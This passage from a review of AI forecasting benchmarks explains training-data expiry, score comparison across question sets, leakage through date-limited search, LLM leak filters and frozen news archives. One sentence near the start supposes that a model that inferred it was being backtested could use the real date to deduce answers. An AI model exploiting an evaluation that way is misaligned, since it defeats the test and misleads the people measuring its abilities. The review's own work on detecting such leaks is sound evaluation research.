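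The release also seems to include questions that resolved early. The latest deadline is 184 days after t0, around the end of 2026, yet every question had resolved by 17 September. A question with a December deadline could be included only if something settled it early, usually by making the answer yes. The prompt instructed the models to forecast as if it were 1 July, but the software that ran OpenAI's models also gave them the actual date. A model that inferred it was being backtested could have used Paleka and colleagues' reasoning to deduce some answers. Requiring deadlines before mid-September would have prevented this.

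### When questions expire

A question expires at a different time for each model, and it remains usable for an old model whose weights never change even after newer models have trained on the answer. So it makes sense to store each answer's earliest public date with the question and compare it with the training dates of every model tested. Li and colleagues say that BioStudyBench's separation from training data ends when models' reported cutoffs pass September 2026, but its tasks start to expire before that. A model with training data up to the end of August could have been trained on the July and August papers, and only the September tasks would still be new to it.

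Forecasting questions stop being valid sooner, when training data passes t0. Suppose t0 is 1 July and the question is about an election in September. Training on news up to mid-August wouldn't reveal the result, but it would give a model an unfair advantage over forecasters who stopped reading on 1 July. If we judge by release date, FABENCH's first set was never safe for most of the models it tested, because developers released all but one of them after t0. Wang and colleagues instead rely on stated or estimated cutoffs and on the models' weak scores without search.

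Because the FABENCH workflow takes the forecast date as an input, testers can run it again whenever a set of questions expires. Wang and colleagues have already run it for 1 March 2026, producing 300 questions from Polymarket and 232 written by agents. Renewing the questions keeps the answers new but makes progress over time harder to measure.

### Comparing scores after the questions change

Question sets differ in difficulty. In the March sets, 22% of the Polymarket questions resolved yes, compared with 63% of the written ones. A forecaster who gave every question its set's percentage as the probability would get a Brier score of about 0.17 on the Polymarket set and 0.23 on the written set. This gap of 0.06 reflects no difference in skill, but it is slightly larger than Qwen3-32B's gain from the Reddit archive of Ye and colleagues.

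One remedy is to estimate how difficult each question was and subtract that from the score. The Forecasting Research Institute adds new questions to its live benchmark, ForecastBench, every two weeks and has to compare models that never answered the same ones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two ways to estimate difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, they use the market's own Brier score as the difficulty. For questions about data series, such as share prices, they fit a statistical model in which each score depends on the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty.

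The second method estimates differences in difficulty using forecasters who answered questions from several periods. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on the spring questions and 0.20 on the autumn ones. If the model hasn't changed, the autumn questions were probably harder by about 0.05, and the tester can subtract that from the scores of newer models that answered only the autumn set. Real estimates combine many such comparisons, each of which adds some error.

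A comparison can be fragile when it depends on many intermediate comparisons. ForecastBench's human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with the superforecasters depends entirely on models that came in between. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same objection to later comparisons in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It adds that developers now know the templates and data series behind many of the questions and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters answered without such preparation.

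The way a benchmark presents its adjusted scores can also mislead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts and their average Brier score remained 0.0173 better than the market's. The published score fell because ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions to produce a score out of 100, and that average had risen. Anyone comparing results from different dates should use the adjusted score before this conversion.

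The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster's error rose only about two thirds as much as the market's. Subtracting the market's full error therefore makes forecasters who happened to face harder questions look better than they are. The effect was tiny for the superforecasters because their mix of questions largely cancelled it out.

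Reusing the same models can link other kinds of tests too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places models from several years on one ability scale, using 40 benchmark measures from 2024 to 2026. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 of them, spread over the whole period, so it helps connect the old measures with the new.

To make scores comparable across question sets, a benchmark that depends on dates should link the sets by running old models on new questions, because a new model may have trained on the answers to the old ones. Testers can keep two or three models with downloadable weights and run them on every new set. The link won't be perfect, because an old model's knowledge becomes more out of date with each set. It may do worse for that reason alone, making the new questions look harder than they are. Letting every model search the same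 frozen archive should reduce this effect.

Paired comparisons, the question-by-question method mentioned earlier, avoid the problem when the aim is only to find out which of two systems is better now, because any difficulty that both systems face cancels out. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of σ, and the two systems' scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is

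standard error = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two systems' mean scores is about 0.011 if both answer the same 200 questions. It would be 0.025 if they answered separate sets of 200, even if the sets were equally difficult. An improvement of 0.03 would be clear with shared questions, but could easily be dismissed as luck with separate sets.

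Missing answers can undo the pairing without being noticed. In FABENCH, two of OpenAI's models declined some political questions, so their averages covered a different set of questions from the other models' averages. Wang and colleagues therefore compared search settings using only the 233 questions that every model had answered in every setting. They estimated uncertainty by randomly resampling those questions, as in FinCutBench, keeping each question's scores together.

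## Why date limits on live search leak, and how far filtering helps

A model in a backtest usually needs sources to read as well as questions to answer. The easiest way to provide them is an ordinary search engine with a date limit, such as Google's "before:" operator, which is meant to return only pages from before a chosen day. The tester doesn't have to build an archive, and the model gets the kind of search it would have in real use. But the engine applies the limit to its own estimate of a page's date, and opening a result loads the current version of the page.

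El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-limited searches leak later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set each forecast date to the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers ran them on Google with the "before:" operator and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter. They fetched 38,879 pages from Google, about 100 per question, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions.

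OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 to 4 for how much information from after the date limit it contained. The prompt included the correct answer and examples based on an invented question about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024. A page scores 0 if it has no later information or only irrelevant later information, such as a 2024 copyright notice. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each grade.

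| Grade | What the page gives away | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | Later news on the topic that wouldn't change a forecast | The treaty's secretariat has renamed a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | A weak hint | X has joined a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament has introduced a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
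| 4 | The answer | An official register shows that X has ratified and Y is not eligible | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people graded 134 of the pages and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's grade matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large gaps more than small ones, was 0.85 out of 1, so most of its errors were probably between neighbouring grades. The researchers also used these pages to check the prompt while refining it, so agreement on new pages might be somewhat lower.

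The percentages in the table depend on how many pages the researchers fetched. With 100 pages per question, a single page with later information is enough to count the question as leaking. An agent that reads only ten pages would encounter fewer such pages. Among individual pages, 33.2% of Google's results and 34.5% of DuckDuckGo's contained some later information.

Leakage was generally more common for older forecast dates, probably because older pages have had longer to pick up new material. Of the pages Google returned for questions opened in 2021, 46.3% contained later information, compared with 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025 (the set had no questions from 2024). DuckDuckGo's figures were within about three points each year. If page age is the reason, a backtest that relies on live search gets easier over time, and a model tested next year may outscore one tested today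 on the same questions without being a better forecaster.

### How later news gets past the date limit

The simplest way for later information to leak is through a page that has been updated since it was first published. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date-limited search returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

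For the same question, the search also returned an article from 2016 whose main text contained nothing new. A box of related articles beside it described a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A tester who compared only the article's text with an old copy would have found no change.

Some pages show the wrong date. El Lahib and colleagues found one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The search engine returned it for a question, opened in November 2021, about whether another state would join the alliance before 2024. Testers sometimes recheck the engine's results against the date printed on each page, but this page would have passed that check too.

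Finally, a page can reveal an answer by leaving something out. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no war. The researchers never graded such an omission above 3, because the list might simply be incomplete. Checking the page's address would have helped here, since it contains "2025/06".

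### How much leakage improves a score

To test whether the leaked pages affected forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff. Each had at least one Google page graded 4. The model forecast every question several times, with a different selection of pages each time.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
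|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Grade 0 with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Giving the model an average of 73.5 clean pages barely improved its score over giving it none, while about five leaking pages cut the score by more than half. The median score of 0.014 with leaking pages corresponds to a probability of about 88% on the correct outcome, compared with 70% when the model had no pages. The mean is much higher because a few forecasts were badly wrong even with the answer available. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the grade 3 pages helped by corroborating the answer, though with 93 questions the gap between 0.108 and 0.129 could be due to chance.

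These results allow a rough estimate of how much leakage would flatter a forecaster in a whole backtest. Suppose 41% of questions have a page that gives the answer, and the model scores 0.108 on those and 0.242 on the rest:

0.41 × 0.108 + 0.59 × 0.242 ≈ 0.187

The score improves by 0.055 even though the forecasting is no better. Qwen3-32B happened to gain the same amount from the Reddit archive of Ye and colleagues, so leakage on this scale could be mistaken for a substantial advance.

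The estimate assumes that the model always finds the revealing page and that the page affects its answer as much among 100 others as it did in a selection of five. This assumption probably overstates the gain. The estimate also assumes that weaker leaks don't help, although another 30% of questions had a page of grade 3. If those questions improved just as much, the gain would be 0.095. Finally, the estimate applies scores from 93 yes-or-no questions to a larger set that included other kinds of question and may have been easier or harder.

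*ForecastGym* (2026) offers a more direct comparison between search results saved while 60 questions were still open and results from searches run after the questions had settled. The searches used commercial services that supply web results to AI agents. All the later searches in the table have a date limit.

| Search | Leaking results | Answer revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the questions were open | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
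| Tavily, afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The leak rate for the saved results is above zero mainly because some answers were already public, or because the model that checked for leaks raised false alarms. The later searches improved the score by 0.030 to 0.144, although the smallest gain, Serper's, was not statistically significant. The rough estimate of 0.055 falls within this range. Tavily's date limit reduced the share of leaking results from 42% to 18%, but Exa's had almost no effect. A fourth service, Parallel, can only exclude pages from *before* a date, which is no use for a backtest.

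### When later events choose the old pages

Even if every page were as it stood on the forecast date, the order of the results could still leak later information. A search engine ranks pages with current software, which reflects what people have since found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. Few people outside the field had heard of the institute before the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which had no special connection with that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

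This is ranking leakage. A forecaster in 2018 could have read the page about the institute, but would have had no reason to pick it out from everything else written about Wuhan. The clue is that the search picked this page, so checking pages one at a time won't reveal it. Paleka and colleagues call their examples strong hints rather than proof, because nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018 to compare the results.

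A smaller system can be rerun. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran a program that finds tables and passages for answering questions and uses a memory of past searches to reorder new results. They kept the documents fixed and changed only whether the memory could include searches made after the one being tested. Including later searches raised the share of relevant items in the top 100 by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in all 12 comparisons.

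This memory made results worse than having none, and including later searches made that harm look a third to a half smaller. A tester could therefore have misjudged the program even though every document was correctly dated. The researchers also simulated a second kind of memory, which improved results, and including later searches inflated its scores by 4.11 to 9.58 points. These experiments show that ranking leakage can occur, but they don't measure how large it is in Google.

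The same problem can affect testers who have already saved their pages. El Lahib and colleagues point out that *Bench to the Future*, a backtest from the company FutureSearch, returns only pages saved before each question resolved but ranks them with live Google search. FutureSim, a benchmark that replays past news, instead has its agent search an offline collection. For ranking, Paleka and colleagues suggest a word-matching method that scores documents by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Another option is an older embedding model, which converts texts to lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared. Either may find worse evidence than a modern search engine, which would make the model being tested look less capable than it is.

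### Asking another model to remove the leaks

Some testers keep live search but have a second language model inspect the results before the forecaster reads them. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, built a filter of this kind. It removes an item if either of these is true:

1. The item states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date.
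2. The item carries a date later than the forecast date, whether as its publication date, its last update or the date of an event in the text.

The filter checks the titles and short extracts in search results, then checks the full page if the forecaster opens it. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester on 17 January 2026, it removed an interview from two days later and a result with the final score in its title. Chai and colleagues chose a language model over a simple date rule because many pages keep the same address while their contents change. For example, the search engine may assign an old date to Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices, even though the table on it runs up to the present.

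Five models were tested on 61 questions from the archive of FutureX, a live benchmark that issues new questions every week. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give most weight to the hardest questions.

| Model | No web access | Open web | Filtered web | Drop from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.08 | 60.64 | 27.13 | 33.51 |
| GLM-5 | 11.75 | 67.45 | 30.94 | 36.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.39 | 69.11 | 35.02 | 34.09 |
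| GPT-5.4 | 15.06 | 64.39 | 33.13 | 31.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.78 | 47.81 | 22.80 | 25.01 |

The drops are large, and individual answers suggest that this is because the filter blocks leaked information. When asked for the highest price Apple shares would reach on 23 January 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the correct figure, $249.41, in all three runs on the open web. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, close to the previous day's high. But the open-web runs had no date limit, so some of the drop comes from blocking leakage that an ordinary date limit would also have prevented.

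Scores with filtered search were still 13 to 25 points higher than scores without web access. Chai and colleagues attribute this to legitimate background evidence, although leaks that the filter missed could explain some of the difference. To test the filter, they sampled 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages and compared its decisions with independent labels, though they don't say who did the labelling. The filter caught 24 of 26 leaks in the search outputs and all 41 in the pages. It also blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages.

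One of the leaks the filter missed concerned which film would top a weekly box-office chart in March 2026. Google had dated a search result to April 2019, but the result's extract listed *Hoppers* first for the weekend of 13–15 March 2026. The filter missed the date in the page's URL and did not link the weekend's takings to the weekly chart.

Chai and colleagues also compared filtered scores with scores on FutureX's live questions from May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92. This is encouraging, but the 11 data points come from only five methods, four of which used GPT-5.4. Three methods contributed three runs each and two contributed one, and all runs of a method were paired with the same live score. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.99.

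Even a high correlation would not rule out leakage. If leaks raised every method's score by ten points, the ranking of the methods and the correlation would stay the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers still need to test directly whether this kind of replay agrees with live performance.

### A filter that knows the answer

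Chai and colleagues give their filter the correct answer so that it can detect pages that reveal it. But honest predictions made before the event can also point to the answer. Two days before the Oscar nominations of January 2026, *Variety* published its final predictions and included *Bugonia* among the likely nominees for Best Picture. The film was nominated, and the filter blocked the article for strongly implying that it would be, even though any forecaster working at the time would have wanted to read the article.

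The filter can mistake a correct prediction for a leak, but it has no such reason to block a wrong one, so its mistakes distort the evidence in one direction. Suppose ten articles written before an election predict the result, and seven name the eventual winner. If the filter removes four of those seven, the remaining articles are evenly split, and the model no longer has good reason to favor the winner. Blocking could also reveal the outcome. The model is notified when a page is restricted, so if it tries to open two predictions and only the one naming candidate A is blocked, it could infer that A won.

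Chai and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that if it misses a leak, the model copies the answer instead of forecasting, while if it wrongly blocks a page, the model only has to search longer. In the *Bugonia* case, the model found similar predictions elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for subjects with plenty of coverage, but weaker when only one or two good sources exist, or when the filter blocks the substitutes for the same reason it blocked the original page.

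*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and uses a filter that receives only the forecast date and the search result, never the question or the answer. The filter removes any result that mentions an event after that date, including scheduled events and speculation, and also removes doubtful cases. The paper tests four models on 300 FutureX questions in each of three settings. GLM-5 scored 45.45 with no search, 72.45 with only a date limit on search, and 56.10 with both the date limit and the filter.

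Across the four models, filtered search raised scores by 10.65 to 18.56 points compared with no search. Removing the filter and keeping only the date limit raised them by another 12.65 to 16.35 points. Even the smallest increase from removing the filter is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark, so a model tested with only a date limit could easily appear to beat a better one tested with a filter. FABENCH, the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), avoids this problem by giving every agent the same questions, forecast date and tools.

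Ma and colleagues caution that not all of the increase comes from leakage. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of what it removed was legitimate, such as event schedules and old predictions. It also made clear errors, once rejecting a page from September 2025 as later than a forecast date in April 2026. Withholding the answer from the filter makes it less biased, but it still removes evidence the model could have used.

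Filtering cannot restore the original text of an updated page. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that first pointed to the wrong outcome and that an editor later corrected. Filtering removes the whole article, so the model is never tested on the misleading version that forecasters read at the time, and it may look better at forecasting than it is.

### What still gets through

Three groups have measured how often information from after the forecast date remains in their search results, and all found rates of about 1.5%. Ma and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 results that had passed their filter, and GPT-6.1 Sol found such information in 137 of them (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. Checking 1,000 results could still miss a leak rate of up to about 0.3%, which would add roughly 30 leaks and bring the total to 1.7%.

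That audit counts only information from after the permitted date, but answers sometimes become public before then. One question asked for the top three in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a recorded resolution date of 8 June. The model could read anything dated up to 7 June, the day of the race. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.3 Codex found a race report and named all three drivers in every run. At its default setting, it answered without searching and got all three wrong every time. The filter followed its rule, but the question's recorded date was wrong.

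Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined four protections for his forecasting agent. He set a date limit on Brave's search engine, had Gemini 3 Flash filter the results, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked any web address named in the question, because the page might show the outcome. He then had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, review 2,272 search results from before the filtering step. It judged that 341 (15%) contained information from after the date limit. The filter caught 320 of these (93.8%) but also dropped 29.9% of the clean results.

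The remaining 21 leaks made up 1.5% of what the agent read. Murphy did not have human reviewers check these verdicts, and he describes one he considers wrong, where Grok flagged a page only because the title of a link on it contained a later date. He also warns that cutting off a data series at the forecast date may not restore the figures available then, because statistical agencies revise past values.

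A 1.5% rate per result can affect a much larger share of questions, because a forecaster reads many results for each one. In Murphy's audit, 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web (18.4%) had at least one flagged result.

Testers can check whether such questions affect the overall score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, estimates from 502 hand-checked searches that about 1.65% of results contained later information. It found no material change in performance after removing every forecast that a checking model had flagged, including the roughly 80% of them that were clean. This is good evidence that the detected leaks did not produce the system's results, but it can't account for any leaks the checking model missed.

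## Building a frozen archive for forecasters to search

A frozen archive prevents most of these leaks because the agent never accesses the live web. How well this works depends on details of the build, which five research teams have handled differently.

FutureSearch has released three editions of Bench to the Future since 2025, each with its own store of web pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, whose questions cover October to December 2025. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news one day at a time from late December 2025 to March 2026, so that agents can revise their forecasts. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast each event on at least three past dates. Hindcast is the Reddit archive by Ye and colleagues (a different Ye), and FABENCH is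 the benchmark by Wang and colleagues with a forecast date of 1 July 2026.

| System | Source | Size | Dating rule | Ranking | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Web pages saved for each question | 15 million documents (second edition) | Saved while the question was open | Live Google order, minus pages not in the archive (second edition) | 1,417 (second edition); 2,386 (third) |
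| FutureSim | CC-News | 7.36 million articles | Publication date | Meaning and keywords | 330 |
| Hindcast | Reddit | 18.3 million posts and comments | Time of posting | Meaning | 216 |
| Forecast-Dojo | CC-News | 18.8 million articles | The page's own date, or the capture date if it has none | Meaning | 230, plus 1,338 for training |
| FABENCH | CC-News and Wikipedia | 20.1 million captures and 684 Wikipedia revisions | Capture date; time of edit for Wikipedia | Keywords | 287 |

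### Collecting and cleaning the documents

A tester can collect pages for particular questions or use an existing collection made for other purposes. FutureSearch saves pages for each question while the question is still open, which brings in relevant material from all over the web. Wang and colleagues object that this requires planning, because nobody can go back and collect pages for a period that has passed. With CC-News, an existing collection, the tester can choose a forecast date years later but gets only news.

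It is better to collect pages for open questions repeatedly than once. Every two days, *ForecastGym* records what four search services return for each open question. This produced an average of 374 different web addresses per question, about three times as many as a single collection.

The next step is to remove duplicates, since news sites reprint each other's stories. After discarding pages that were not in English or had poor text, Forecast-Dojo had 26.5 million articles. It then removed about 195,000 with the same address as another article, 5.6 million with the same title as one from the same week, and 1.1 million with nearly the same text as another. Limiting the collection to the required period left 18.8 million.

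When articles had matching titles or text, the team kept the earliest, so a story becomes searchable on the day it first ran. But matching by title would remove most instalments of a daily column that is always called "Markets today". Removing repeated addresses can also discard a version that forecasters need, because two captures of one address may hold different versions of the article, and the earlier one may be the only one safe to show. An archive that serves many forecast dates should keep every version whose text changed.

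Quality filters can also let in later information. Hindcast leaves out Reddit posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments, but some of the votes and comments it counts may have arrived after t0. A post that nobody noticed at the time could pass the filter because later events made it interesting. The effect is probably small, but a filter based on the text alone would avoid it.

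### Page dates or capture dates

Forecast-Dojo and FABENCH both use CC-News but date its articles differently. Forecast-Dojo uses the dates that publishers embed in their pages for search engines, with a publication date for 58.6% of articles and a modification date for 28.3%. It uses the capture date for the remaining 13.1%. FABENCH uses the capture date for every news page.

In the earlier strike example, the only copy of an article dated 1 January included news of a settlement, added on 10 January. For a forecast date of 5 January, Forecast-Dojo's rule would admit the edited article if it relied on the publication date. Using the modification date would exclude the article, but only if the publisher had updated that date. FABENCH's rule would exclude it either way.

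The rules give different results only for articles published before the forecast date and captured after it. FABENCH has a single forecast date, but Forecast-Dojo's evaluation set has 797 combinations of event and date, and the problem recurs at each of them.

As a further safeguard in Forecast-Dojo, Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 highest-ranked documents from a set of searches for each event and looked for signs of the outcome. The team dropped any event it flagged. This must have removed some leaks, but agents read far more widely than that. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 137 research tool calls per forecast.

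The cut-off hour also matters. FABENCH admits only documents that were public before 00:00 on 1 July. Forecast-Dojo admits everything dated on the forecast day but compares the agent with the market's average price over that day, so the agent can read an evening report that traders had not seen for most of the day. The simplest way to find out whether such choices affect the scores is to store both dates for every document, run the backtest under each rule, and compare the results.

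### Searching without help from later events

The tester builds an index to make millions of documents searchable. A keyword index finds documents that share words with the query. An index of embeddings can also find documents that express the same meaning in different words. FutureSim combines the two methods and returns five passages of 512 tokens per search.

The software should apply the date limit before it ranks anything. If it instead took the 20 best matches from the whole archive and then removed the late ones, only two results might remain for a subject that became famous after t0. The agent would lose useful evidence, and it could guess from the shortage that the subject was about to be in the news. Forecast-Dojo applies the date limit before ranking and checks the date again whenever an agent opens an article. Hindcast's five tools for searching and browsing Reddit all check each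 document's posting time against t0.

Late documents can affect the order of the early ones even after they are removed from the search results. FABENCH ranks its archive with BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. A simple version of that weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose an archive has a million documents from before t0, and 100 of them mention an obscure strait. The word's weight is ln(10,000), or 9.2. Now suppose the tester calculates the weights after adding a million later documents, 50,000 of which mention the strait because of a crisis there. The weight falls to 3.7, which can reorder the old articles. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting words only in documents from before t0.

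An embedding model can also contain later knowledge, because it too was trained on text. Goel and colleagues chose one whose training ended in mid-2025, several months before their simulation begins.

The second edition of Bench to the Future uses RetroSearch, which gives up some of this protection to stay close to real search. FutureSearch explains that RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Google, drops every result that has no stored copy, and has a language model write new extracts from the stored text. Agents get results in a realistic order, but with the ranking leakage described earlier. The same query can also return different results next month, even though the stored documents don't change.

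Simpler ranking can make forecasts less accurate. When *ForecastGym* gave Gemini 3.8 Flash all the evidence collected so far on each question, the model's last forecasts had a Brier score of 0.227. When the model had to search the same evidence with BM25, the score worsened to 0.249.

### Isolating the agent and recording what it reads

The programs that run commercial models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have built-in web search, and an agent that can run commands can download a page directly. Goel and colleagues therefore run each agent in a sandbox whose only internet connection is to the company that hosts the model. The agent can open only the folders of articles up to the simulated day. It can't see the benchmark's code, the full dataset or the files from other runs.

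They had tried an outside search service, Brave, but found that it leaked later information. When the simulated date was 30 January 2026 and the search was cut off at that date, Brave returned a page that named the medallists of an Olympic downhill race held in February.

FABENCH returns the same error message whether a page is withheld, blocked or unavailable, so an agent can't learn anything from which pages fail to open. It also blocks 14 prediction-market sites, where an agent could copy the crowd's forecast.

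Finally, the tester should log every query, result and document, with a hash of the text, so that they can investigate a suspicious success. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Claude Opus 5 had beaten other models by the most, and found that every source the model's argument depended on predated the question. Most of these wins came from correctly doubting that something would happen by a deadline.

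### Adding screened web pages

An archive of news lacks many company, regulator and agency pages. To reach them, FABENCH's standard setting fills half of each list of search results from the archive and half from the live web, after a language model has screened the web pages. The reviewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the forecast date and the page, but not the question or the answer. It follows this rule:

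1. Remove navigation, advertisements, recommended stories and live widgets.
2. Judge whether everything that remains could have been public before t0. Forecasts and plans published before then are acceptable.
3. If the timing is unclear, run up to two searches and read up to three pages to settle it.
4. Withhold the whole page if it contains later information or its timing is still unclear.

The reviewer has no information about the outcome, so it can't block an old prediction for being right. The filter by Chai and colleagues did this with a prediction about the Oscar nominations.

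In the runs that used only screened web search, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages for containing later information. Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, with low and high reasoning effort. It made the same decision both times for 95.7% of them. It passed only 14 pages (0.5%) at low effort that it judged at high effort to contain later information.

This check shows that the reviewer is consistent, but not that it is right. A model that misses a clue at low effort may miss it at high effort too, and nobody compared the reviewer's decisions with human judgments. The web half of the results also comes from Google, so it has the same ranking leakage that Wang and colleagues criticize in Bench to the Future.

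### Where retrieval helps and where it hurts

FABENCH reports its results on the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score (BS) to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √BS)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 with both the archive and the web, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.173. Near that score, one point on the index equals about 0.008 on the Brier scale.

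In FABENCH, retrieval raised the scores of all eight models that used it, by an average of 3.4 points in the standard setting. It also improved the results of all 12 models in Forecast-Dojo and the Brier scores of eight of nine models in Hindcast. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 gave the right answer about twice as often when it could plan its own searches as when it received the results of a single query.

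The averages hide large differences between subjects. The Hindcast team counted the questions that each model got right only with retrieval and subtracted those it got right only without. Pooled over eight models, the difference was +16 for sports and +12 for awards, but −31 for entertainment. Nearly all of the entertainment questions asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without retrieval usually answered no. Models with retrieval found fans predicting a hit and treated their enthusiasm as evidence.

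FABENCH contains similar cases. Before a Bank of Korea meeting in July 2026, models without search gave a 60% to 83% chance that interest rates would stay the same, as they had for a long time. With search, they found a split vote and warnings from the governor, and every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less. The bank raised rates. But web search worsened forecasts of whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its crew capsule by 15 September. The launch did not take place by then, yet four models gave it a 50% to 75% chance with web search alone, while none went above 40% with the archive alone. In the two cases the researchers examined, the models had relied on a launch window reported on social media over a more recent official statement that pointed to the end of the year or later.

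These results are compatible with the overall gains, because retrieval helps when the archive contains facts that bear on the outcome and can hurt when it contains mainly opinions about that outcome. Geopolitics, where much of the coverage is commentary, was the only subject in FABENCH on which the archive lowered the average score.

Even the overall gain may depend on the questions and the search budget. FABENCH tested three models on its earlier set of 232 written questions, with an older version of the environment and at most 20 tool calls per question. Two of them did slightly worse with the archive than with nothing.

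### Agents against prediction markets

When agents are compared with market prices from the forecast date, the systems seem to disagree. In Forecast-Dojo, all 12 models did worse than the market. In FABENCH, the leading agents matched it, and the best three scored slightly higher. *ForecastGym* offers a third comparison. (Hindcast was designed for one too, but its results tables don't include the market's score.)

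| | Forecast-Dojo | FABENCH | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 230 events, 797 forecast dates | 54 questions, one forecast date | 144 questions, two to seven dates each |
| Markets | Regular trading on most days | No minimum volume | Priced between 10% and 90% when selected |
| What agents could read | News archive | Archive and screened web | Saved search results |
| Score | Multi-option Brier, 0 to 2 | Brier Index | Brier, 0 to 1 |
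| Best agent and market | 0.546 and 0.498 | Agent 2.7 points above the market | 0.217 and 0.176 |

The scores in the table are on different scales. Most of Forecast-Dojo's questions have several possible answers, and its Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. If a forecaster gives 70% to the right answer of a yes-or-no question, the usual score is 0.3², or 0.09, while Forecast-Dojo's is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. A score of 0.546 on Forecast-Dojo's scale is better than the 0.771 a forecaster would get by spreading the probability equally over the options.

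The choice of markets probably explains part of why agents trail the market in Forecast-Dojo but match it in FABENCH, which a difference of scale can't explain. Forecast-Dojo includes only markets with steady trading, whose prices should reflect the judgment of many people. The median lifetime trading volume of FABENCH's markets was about $10,400, and the smallest was $732. Prices in such thin markets can be stale or depend on a few traders, which makes them easier to match. Also, 21 of FABENCH's 54 questions didn't come from Polymarket, so the researchers paired them with contracts on the same events. Of those contracts, 19 had a different settling source or postponement rule.

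The small sample matters even more. With the spread and correlation assumed earlier for paired comparisons (σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8), the standard error of a difference over 54 questions is

0.25 × √(2 × 0.2/54) ≈ 0.022

The 95% margin is about 0.042 on the Brier scale, or five points on the Brier Index, so an agent that scores 2.7 points above the market could easily be a worse forecaster than the market.

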